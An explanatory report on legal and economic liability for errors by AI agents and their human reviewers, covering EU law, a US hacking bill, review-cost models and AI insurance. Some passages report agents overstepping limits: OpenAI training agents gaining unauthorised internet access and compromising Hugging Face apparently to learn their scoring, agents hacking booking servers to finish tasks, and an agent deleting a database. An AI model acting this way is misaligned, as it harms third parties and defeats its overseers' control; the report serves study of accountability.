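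Article 14 also requires the vendor to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the system. Critics could object that awareness is a weak remedy, since a recruiter who can define automation bias may still approve nearly everything when the agent is usually right and 300 applications are waiting. The managers in the ALEX-3 experiment knew their job was to find errors and still missed most of them. The Act's requirements for good design and adequate support could do more than awareness, but only if regulators interpret them as covering workloads as well as training.

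An agent's work rarely has the clear points of intervention that the usual models of oversight assume. Baum and colleagues recommend setting limits in advance, and suggest that these limits, revised as the supervisor inspects the agent's work, could satisfy Article 14 instead. If regulators agree, a supervisor's job would include writing good instructions, and her employer would have to give her authority over those instructions.

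### Defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into their own laws. A claimant must prove the defect, the harm, and the causal link between them, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

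The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for those purposes. If a defective home assistant permanently deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim for a resulting financial loss, such as the cost of trying to recover them. Lemkin could not have claimed for a database of business contacts. The restaurant could not claim either, because only individuals can claim and a purely financial loss doesn't count.

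When the Directive does apply, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, or reduce what it owes by showing that someone else was careless too. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only its one-third share of the $129 million in compensation. If a European court found a car defective after a similar crash, the manufacturer could owe the victims their full compensation, though no punitive damages under the Directive.

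This rule does not clear a careless supervisor of responsibility. If a hospital's defective AI software recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse approves it without looking, the patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer. National law may then allow the manufacturer to recover part of the money from the hospital or, less plausibly, from the nurse. The patient doesn't have to wait for them to settle their shares.

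### The hacking bill in Congress

American legislators have been most concerned with agents that break into computers. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports a policy researcher's account of the best-known case, which involved agents in an OpenAI training run between May and July 2026. The agents used a software package manager as a message board, gained internet access without permission and targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently trying to find out how the training run was scoring their work. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

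The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits this case badly. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to hack anyone. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports of what happened would read like a criminal indictment if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". His comparison is effective, but it treats software as an employee, which the law does not currently do.

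Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that after several such incidents, AI companies can no longer claim ignorance. This is a good argument that they know the risk, but a weaker one that they know about a particular break-in. Criminal law often distinguishes between knowing that something will happen and recklessly risking it.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could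 sue to stop them.

The bill would not help the restaurant. The bookkeeping firm had given its agent permission to draft payments, so the overpayment involved no hacking. The false tip to the Philadelphia police probably wouldn't count as hacking either, since the agent used a public form.

The bill's effect on an employee who runs an agent is less clear. Murphy spoke of prison for the heads of big AI companies, but MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". An engineer who had seen an agent break out of its restrictions, and then ran it again with full internet access, might fit that description. Her employer could pay damages for her, but she would have to serve any prison sentence herself, so it would matter a great deal whether the recklessness must be hers or her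 company's, particularly if a manager had ordered her to run the agent.

The bill has not passed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists it and a similar House bill, the CLAIM Act, among the measures that the Congress meeting in January may take up. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new Congress and may get some Republican support, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

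Claimants are already suing without waiting for Congress to act. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's hacking and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a case that could test how far up a company personal responsibility goes. Neither plaintiff has sued the engineers who ran the agents.

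### Singapore's class-booking agent

IMDA's framework for agents, which recommends human checkpoints for payments, is guidance, so a Singaporean firm doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it. A court might still consider the framework when deciding what reasonable care required. IMDA also convened a group of lawyers and technologists, who published a discussion paper on liability in May 2026.

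The Business Times describes one of the paper's examples. A woman tells her personal agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information in the process. According to its recorded reasoning, the agent would normally check with her first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

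A victim of the leak who sued for negligence would have difficulty proving each part of the claim. The company that built the model may never have heard of the company whose server the agent hacked, so it might deny owing a duty of care to that company's customers. The harm also has to be of a foreseeable kind, and a data leak is a surprising result of booking a class. The cause could be the user's instruction, the deployer's safety rules or the model's training, and the victim is unlikely to have the logs needed to tell which.

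These difficulties are more serious for some defendants than for others. After the Hugging Face incident, a vendor can hardly claim that nobody could foresee an agent hacking a server to finish a task. The sleeping user has a much better claim to ignorance, because she gave an ordinary instruction and had no chance to intervene. Judging from the agent's own record, one inexpensive precaution would be software that halts the agent when it is denied access and makes it wait for an answer. The vendor or the deployer could have built this, but probably not the user.

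One way to avoid these arguments is to make certain companies pay whether or not they were careless. The Business Times objects that a company that tests its agent thoroughly would be as liable as one that does not, so no company would have a reason to test. This is mostly wrong, because testing would still reduce the number of accidents a company had to pay for. If £20,000 of testing cut the expected harm from £100,000 to £30,000, the company would save £50,000 overall. The objection is stronger if the company's insurer charges everyone the same premium, or if the company could not afford to pay its victims.

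### Dogs and their owners

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to draw on medieval English rules for dogs, foxes and wolves for AI systems. They classify a system by how dangerous it is and whether a person or organisation can answer for it.

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
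|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives business advice | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have modified |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create other agents without oversight |

The researchers compare AI agents to animals. The owner of a "Pomeranian" or a "pit bull" must compensate its victims, and pit bulls need closer regulation. People mostly tolerate "foxes", though someone who released a malicious model or was extremely careless could still be liable. The researchers want regulators to keep "wolves" away from anything dangerous. Weinstock suggests that risky agents carry digital "dog tags", standard records of their owner, identity, permissions, capabilities and authority. If nobody can trace an agent to a person, he suggests treating it somewhat like a corporation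 and paying victims from insurance pools or government funds.

Dog tags are the most practical part of the proposal, because a victim has to identify a defendant before any liability rule can help. They would have made the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face easier to trace. Those agents fit the researchers' description of a pit bull better than that of a wolf, because they had an obvious owner, and an owner who loses control of a dangerous animal still owns it. Harvard Magazine, however, presents the attack as one version of a wolf problem.

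The proposal is less useful inside an organisation. If a dog bites a child while a paid walker is in charge of it, the walker's responsibility depends on whether she dropped the lead or the owner gave her six large dogs at once. The accounts agent's tag would name the bookkeeping firm, which is all the restaurant needs to make a claim, but it would not record how many payments the finance director had told the payments manager to approve that afternoon.

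## When responsibility passes to the supervisor: the cases compared

A tag on the accounts agent would tell the restaurant to sue the bookkeeping firm, but the firm would still have to decide whether to blame the payments manager. One argument is that she inherited responsibility for the agent's errors when she became its reviewer. It has three premises:

1. The supervisor accepted the job of checking the agent's work.
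2. A reasonable review would have caught the error.
3. She had the time, information and authority to carry out such a review.

The conclusion is that the supervisor is responsible for the error, meaning that she deserves a good part of the blame. She may not have to pay, since her firm is usually liable for her negligence, and other people may deserve blame too. If all three premises are true, the conclusion is hard to avoid, because she could have prevented the harm and knew that doing so was her job. But in many of the cases, at least one premise is false.

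### Accepting the job

Lawyers accept responsibility most clearly, by signing what they file. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* therefore punished a practice head who had barely looked at the motions that carried his name, but not a lawyer whose name a colleague had added by mistake.

A supervisor's name on a decision is weaker evidence of responsibility when nobody expects the supervisor to review that decision. In the last stage of Utah's acne pilot, a doctor's name appears on prescriptions that she may never see. She may have accepted some responsibility for the rules the AI follows, but she has not agreed to check each prescription. Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation has to assign oversight explicitly and train the people who do it.

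When nobody reviews what an AI agent does, there is no supervisor to hold responsible for its errors, and the deployer is the obvious party to answer for them. Nobody at Air Canada approved the chatbot's answer to Moffatt, and nobody at Anthropic approved the false tip to the Philadelphia police. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an AI agent can't owe the loyalty and care that a human agent owes the person she acts for, so the duty has to move to someone else, such as the deployer. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a similar view from the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

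People also accept jobs that later change. Suppose the finance director introduced the quota after the payments manager had agreed to review payments. She would not have agreed to the quota when she took the job, but if she then approved payments for months without telling anyone that twenty seconds was too short, she would deserve some blame for her silence.

### Catching the error

A reasonable review would have caught the false citations in the legal cases and the invented books in Deloitte's welfare report. It would probably have caught the fish invoice too, if the payments manager had opened it. It is much less likely to catch a relevant case that a research agent wrongly discarded, or a faint bleed on a scan.

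Managers in the ALEX-3 experiment found only 41 per cent of the errors, so a competent reviewer may not have noticed the error in a given case. When most competent people would miss an error, missing it is poor evidence of carelessness. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a similar result from medicine. Forty clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. However, these figures are averages over many errors, and a payment ten times the usual size, flagged in red, is easier to spot than most.

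### Time, information and authority

The lawyer who signed the motions in *Johnson v. Dunn* had the authority, time and information he needed. The payments manager had authority but only twenty seconds, and she may not have been able to see the amount. If she lacked the time or information, most of the blame belongs to whoever withheld it, and that person is usually easy to identify. Donna Wilczek, an executive at the invoicing software company Basware, makes this distinction in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* In her view, an executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for that design, while an employee who reviews one exception is responsible only for the decision she can actually make.

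Responsibility passes to the supervisor only if she also has real authority over the agent's decision. Bauer reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a person who can't overturn its output. By the same reasoning, if the agent's decision stands whatever the reviewer does, approving it doesn't make her responsible for it.

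Sometimes no single organisation has the information needed to trace an error. An opinion column in Observer describes a hypothetical case in which one agent helps with a diagnosis, another writes the prescription, a third checks it at the pharmacy and a drone delivers the wrong drug. Each company has a log of what its own system did, but none recorded what passed between them. The columnist expects the blame to fall on whoever the patient can see. A pharmacist who checked everything on her screen might take the blame for an error that happened before the order reached her.

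### Nine cases side by side

| Case | Who could have caught or prevented the error | Who had authority to stop it | Who paid | Who took the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Three lawyers, with a spot check | The same lawyers | No fines; the firm paid to check its other filings | The three lawyers, by name |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* | Lawyers at both firms | Lawyers at both firms | The firms, $31,100 | The firms |
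| Deloitte's welfare report | Staff who reviewed the citations | The partner in charge | Deloitte, A$97,587 | Deloitte; a partner reportedly left |
| Replit's deleted database | Replit or Lemkin, by restricting access | Replit and Lemkin | Replit restored the data | Replit |
| Amazon's Kiro | Whoever set up the agent's access | Amazon | No known payment | An unnamed "user" |
| False tip in Philadelphia | Anthropic, by blocking forms | Anthropic | No known payment | Anthropic |
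| Uber crash in Tempe | Vasquez on the road; Uber beforehand | Vasquez and Uber | Uber | Vasquez, convicted; Uber, criticised |
| Tesla crash in Key Largo | McGee on the road; Tesla beforehand | McGee and Tesla | McGee settled; Tesla owes about $243 million but has appealed | McGee 67%, Tesla 33% |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Air Canada | Air Canada | Air Canada, C$812 | Air Canada |

No employee in the table is known to have paid compensation for an agent's error. McGee settled with his victims, but he was driving his own car. The named individuals who took formal blame were three lawyers and two drivers. All five had a personal legal duty they could have met by taking a simple precaution, such as looking up a citation or watching the road. At Deloitte and Amazon, where employees owed their duties mainly to their employer, outsiders never learned who had made the mistake.

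These cases became public because someone complained, sued or investigated. The table leaves out errors that reviewers caught and reviewers whom firms quietly dismissed, so it can't show how often employees take the blame in private.

### Who could prevent the error most cheaply?

Economists ask which rule would reduce future losses, rather than who deserves blame. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to charge the loss to the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents.

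*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposed asking which party was best placed to compare those costs and act on the comparison. The payments manager could have prevented the overpayment by spending half a minute on one invoice, but only the finance director could compare the cost of slower reviews with the cost of errors and change the quota.

Responsibility also depends on the type of error. The signer is the person who can most easily check a citation. The deployer can block a £41,500 payment with a limit that takes minutes to set. If a model misreads handwritten decimal points, the vendor can correct the fault for every customer at once. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports an allegation from Australia that a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it hacked the booking system and removed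 someone else. More careful supervision could hardly have prevented that unless he had been watching at the time.

Writers who look for a single answer to who is responsible tend to disagree because they have different errors in mind. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) summarises several economic analyses that usually assign responsibility to the developer, especially as systems become more autonomous and operators know less about them. Lawfare has published a similar argument, based on developers' control over training data and safeguards. A Cato Institute commentary concludes that a stockbroker that breaks securities law while using a general-purpose model could probably have prevented the violation more cheaply than the model's maker. Buiten (2024), in *Product liability for defective AI*, would divide responsibility according to each side's relative control and awareness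 of the risk, which accommodates both examples.

Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, adds that the party who pays should be one that would change its behaviour at the prospect of paying. Consumers often don't, so Logue wants manufacturers and deployers to cover all physical injuries from AI, regardless of fault. The same objection applies to blaming a reviewer who already checks as fast as she can, because the threat of blame can't give her more than twenty seconds.

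### Should the reviewer's side or the vendor pay?

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) uses a mathematical model to compare holding the customer liable for harm to others with holding the developer liable. The developer decides how much to spend on accuracy, which the customer can't observe. The customer decides whether to use the AI and whether to pay for an imperfect check of its output. If the customer is liable, it has the right incentive to check, but the developer has too little reason to improve the product. If the developer is liable, the reverse tends to happen.

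In the model, making the customer liable is worthwhile only if it leads the customer to check and the checking matters enough. Once the technology is accurate enough to need no supervision, the developer should be liable. The stage before that is dangerous because customers may stop checking as the AI improves, although they still should. The model treats the customer as one decision-maker, so it can't distinguish the finance director from the payments manager.

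Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, focus on users whose attention drifts. In their example, an automated car with high autonomy needs its driver less often than one with low autonomy, but she causes more harm when it needs her because she has stopped paying attention. Each intervention also takes effort, which they value at 40.

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
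|---|---|---|
| Chance that the driver must step in | 60% | 20% |
| Expected harm when she does | 20 | 30 |
| Development cost | 5 | 25 |
| Total cost to society | 41 | 39 |
| Maker's profit if the driver pays for harm | 11 | 7 |
| Maker's profit if the maker pays for harm | −1 | 1 |

The total for low autonomy, for example, is 5 + 0.6 × (20 + 40) = 41. Society would be better off with the more autonomous car, but the maker builds it only if it has to pay for the harm. However, a maker that pays for harm can earn 2 instead of 1 by charging a higher price, which a quarter of drivers will refuse to pay because they underestimate their own inattention. Those drivers then go without a safer car.

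*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that when nobody could practicably have prevented an error, punishing the human behind the agent deters nothing and may be unfair. This is a strong argument for sparing a reviewer from liability, but a weaker one for sparing a deployer, which could have decided not to use the agent for that job.

### What review costs and what it catches

Suppose a firm's agents produce 500 outputs a week, and 4 per cent are wrong. Reviewing every output for five minutes takes about 42 hours, more than one person's working week, and costs $2,500 at $60 an hour. If the review catches half of the 20 errors, the firm pays $250 for each error caught, so the review is worth its cost only if the average error costs more than $250.

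Now suppose the firm halves the time, and the review catches 30 per cent of the errors.

| | Five minutes each | Two and a half minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a week | 42 | 21 |
| Cost a week | $2,500 | $1,250 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 6 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 14 |
| Cost per error caught | $250 | $208 |

The full review would catch four more errors than the shorter one for an extra $1,250, or about $313 each. If an average error costs $1,000, choosing the shorter review saves the firm $1,250 in wages but loses it $4,000. On these figures, the firm should skip review when an average error costs less than $208, choose the shorter review when it costs between $208 and about $313, and pay for the full review above that.

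American judges sometimes use a similar comparison to decide whether someone was negligent. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a person should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. A firm that refused to spend $2,500 to prevent $10,000 of expected losses would fail this test.

Even with the full five minutes, the reviewer misses ten errors a week. If the firm treated each one as her failure, it would be blaming her even though she had done the job it paid her to do.

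### Who has a reason to look?

The firm will make this calculation using only the costs it expects to bear. Suppose an average error costs $1,000, but $800 of that falls on clients who never notice, or on a reviewer whom the firm can blame to keep its clients. The firm's own cost is $200, too little to justify even the short review. The firm might still want a reviewer's name in the approval log. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that follow risk-management procedures perfunctorily, without reducing risk. They also say that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem of its 737 MAX-8, and that pilots never learned of important differences from an earlier version.

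A reviewer who bears little or none of the cost of an error has little financial reason to check carefully. In the example, checking one output for five minutes has a 2 per cent chance of catching an error (0.04 × 0.5). If a caught error saves the firm $1,000, the check is worth $20 to the firm. If a missed error would reduce the reviewer's bonus by $50, the check is worth only $1 to her, and she may prefer to spend the five minutes on other work.

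Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, develop this idea into a model of a rational worker:

gain from checking = (chance the AI is wrong) × (value to her of correcting it) × (chance her effort reveals the error) − (cost of that effort)

A worker can therefore check too little without being lazy or biased. A more accurate AI makes checking less worthwhile to her, and a small difference in skill can determine whether she checks at all. To illustrate the model, Huang and colleagues use data on one clinician reading chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts completely on 17 of 38 cases. With AI, the clinician matched them on 15 and took about a third less time. The researchers infer that the clinician had a 9 per cent chance of detecting an AI error. Data from one person on 38 cases can't test the theory, but a firm could use the same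 calculation to estimate its own reviewers' detection rates.

In the model, workers check more when the firm rewards checks it can observe, but tight time limits can make them check less. This suggests that a firm should judge the reviewer on whether she reviewed the work properly, and should itself bear the cost of the errors that get through.

### What insurers will cover

A firm can also pass the cost of errors to an insurer, though this became harder in 2026. Businesses often have general liability insurance, which mainly covers injury and property damage, and professional liability (errors and omissions) insurance, which pays for mistakes in their services. Until recently most policies did not mention AI, so insurers often covered its errors by default. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting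 Company that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI is in this "silent" cover. Some people in the industry consider such warnings a way to sell new insurance.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes injury, property damage and advertising claims from general liability policies. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) stresses that the exclusions are optional for insurers and that many traditional policies still cover AI losses. But Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional policies. *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article, adds that the insurer AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI but had no immediate plans to do so.

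Professional policies matter more to the bookkeeping firm. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes one insurer's exclusion of claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. If the firm's policy had that clause, the firm would probably have to reimburse the restaurant itself. Even without an exclusion, an insurer might dispute the claim. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* warns that insurers may argue that relying on AI output is not a professional service.

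Having a reviewer can therefore affect whether the firm is covered. In one of National Law Review's examples, an AI scribe writes a false note about a patient. If the doctor reads the note and misses the error, her policy should cover it as an ordinary malpractice claim. Cover is less certain if the note automatically triggers a prescription. So a firm whose policy has no AI exclusion has a financial reason to put a person in the process, even one with too little time to catch anything, because her mistake is easier to insure than the agent's. But if the firm describes its use of AI inaccurately when it applies for insurance, the insurer may have grounds to cancel the policy. The bookkeeping firm would be unwise to write that a manager reviews every payment without mentioning the twenty seconds.

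Specialist insurers now sell separate cover for AI. Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million in cover per organisation, including for agents that make wrong decisions or misuse tools. According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), Armilla tests a customer's models before insuring them and does not cover medical diagnosis or mental health. The article also describes a property company that tried to insure its agent as a regular employee but had to buy a special policy instead.

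Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports on another policy for businesses whose AI agents act for them. The policy will be available from 1 January 2027 and may cover misdirected transactions and agents that act without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. If the payments manager approved a wrong payment, the agent had the required approval, so a claim might depend on whether the policy also treats the agent's draft as an inaccurate output. Chaucer and Armilla (2026) try to prevent such disputes by selling AI cover alongside professional cover, with rules agreed in advance for dividing a loss between the two.

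### A named owner who can stop the agent

The most common proposal is to name one person who answers for each agent and can change or suspend it. ITPro and the Observer column recommend this, and the columnist compares this person to a manager who answers for a team without reading every email. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that, after published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, a responsible director could not approve an agent unless its authority was limited and could be revoked.

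Most support for named owners is opinion, much of it from people who sell related software. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that kill switches and rollbacks may fail when an agent's actions are irreversible. But naming an owner is sound if that person controls the conditions of review. In the bookkeeping firm, that means naming the finance director rather than the payments manager, because of the two, only the director can change the quota.

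### Limits on one person's workload

In *'Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not'*, Observer columnist Lichtenberg (2026) describes a report by Accenture and the Wharton School that warns of this mismatch between agents and the people who answer for them. Lichtenberg suggests that a person can read the output of five agents, has to sample the output of 30, and must rely largely on logs for 300. These numbers are rough guesses, and the number of agents is the wrong thing to limit, because one agent may produce a report a week while another makes a thousand payments.

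*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead recommends a maximum review load per person for each level of risk. If the queue exceeds that limit, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. A person who can review carefully for 25 hours a week could handle 300 outputs at five minutes each, so the firm with 500 would need a second reviewer.

Researchers have better evidence for the problem than for any particular limit. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites findings that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at recovering when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that people often can't keep up with the demands of watching agents in real time.

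### Reviewing by risk

A firm can reduce the workload by reviewing only the outputs that matter most. Suppose 50 of the 500 weekly outputs are large payments, containing two errors that cost $5,000 each, and the other 450 contain 18 errors that cost $50 each. Reviewing the large payments for five minutes each costs $250 and, at the same 50 per cent catch rate, saves $5,000. Reviewing the rest costs $2,250 and saves $450. The firm should review all the large payments and only sample the others, to check that its assumptions about them are still true.

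It also needs to know whether the reviewer is catching errors, which approval rates measure poorly when errors are rare. Daria Hvizdalova, an executive at the automation company Make, told ITPro that a 99 per cent approval rate probably indicates a rubber stamp. In the original example, though, even a perfect reviewer would approve 96 per cent of outputs, while one who catches half the errors would approve 98 per cent and a hurried one who catches 30 per cent would approve 98.8 per cent.

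Planting known errors, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends, distinguishes these reviewers much better. Out of 100 planted errors, the careful reviewer would catch about 50 and the hurried one about 30. If every reviewer caught a smaller share when the quota rose, the firm would have evidence that the quota was at fault rather than the reviewers. The firm would have to remove any planted errors the reviewers missed before any money moved.

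### Indemnity for employees

An employer can promise to pay an employee's legal costs and any damages if someone sues her over an agent's error. California employers generally have to do this. A wider promise would also protect her from discipline when she reviewed the work properly and still missed something. The employer would have less to gain from blaming her and more reason to fund effective review.

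A protected reviewer may stop checking carefully. To guard against this, the firm could exclude recklessness and ignoring a clear alert from the promise, and plant errors to check that she is still paying attention. It should also keep her accountable for the review itself, since accountability for accuracy reduced errors among the students in the flight simulator, though the evidence from pilots was weaker.

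An indemnity covers financial losses, but the individuals in the table mostly suffered in other ways. Butler Snow could have paid any fine for its lawyers, and Uber could settle with Herzberg's family, but neither could take on the lawyers' public reprimands or Vasquez's probation.
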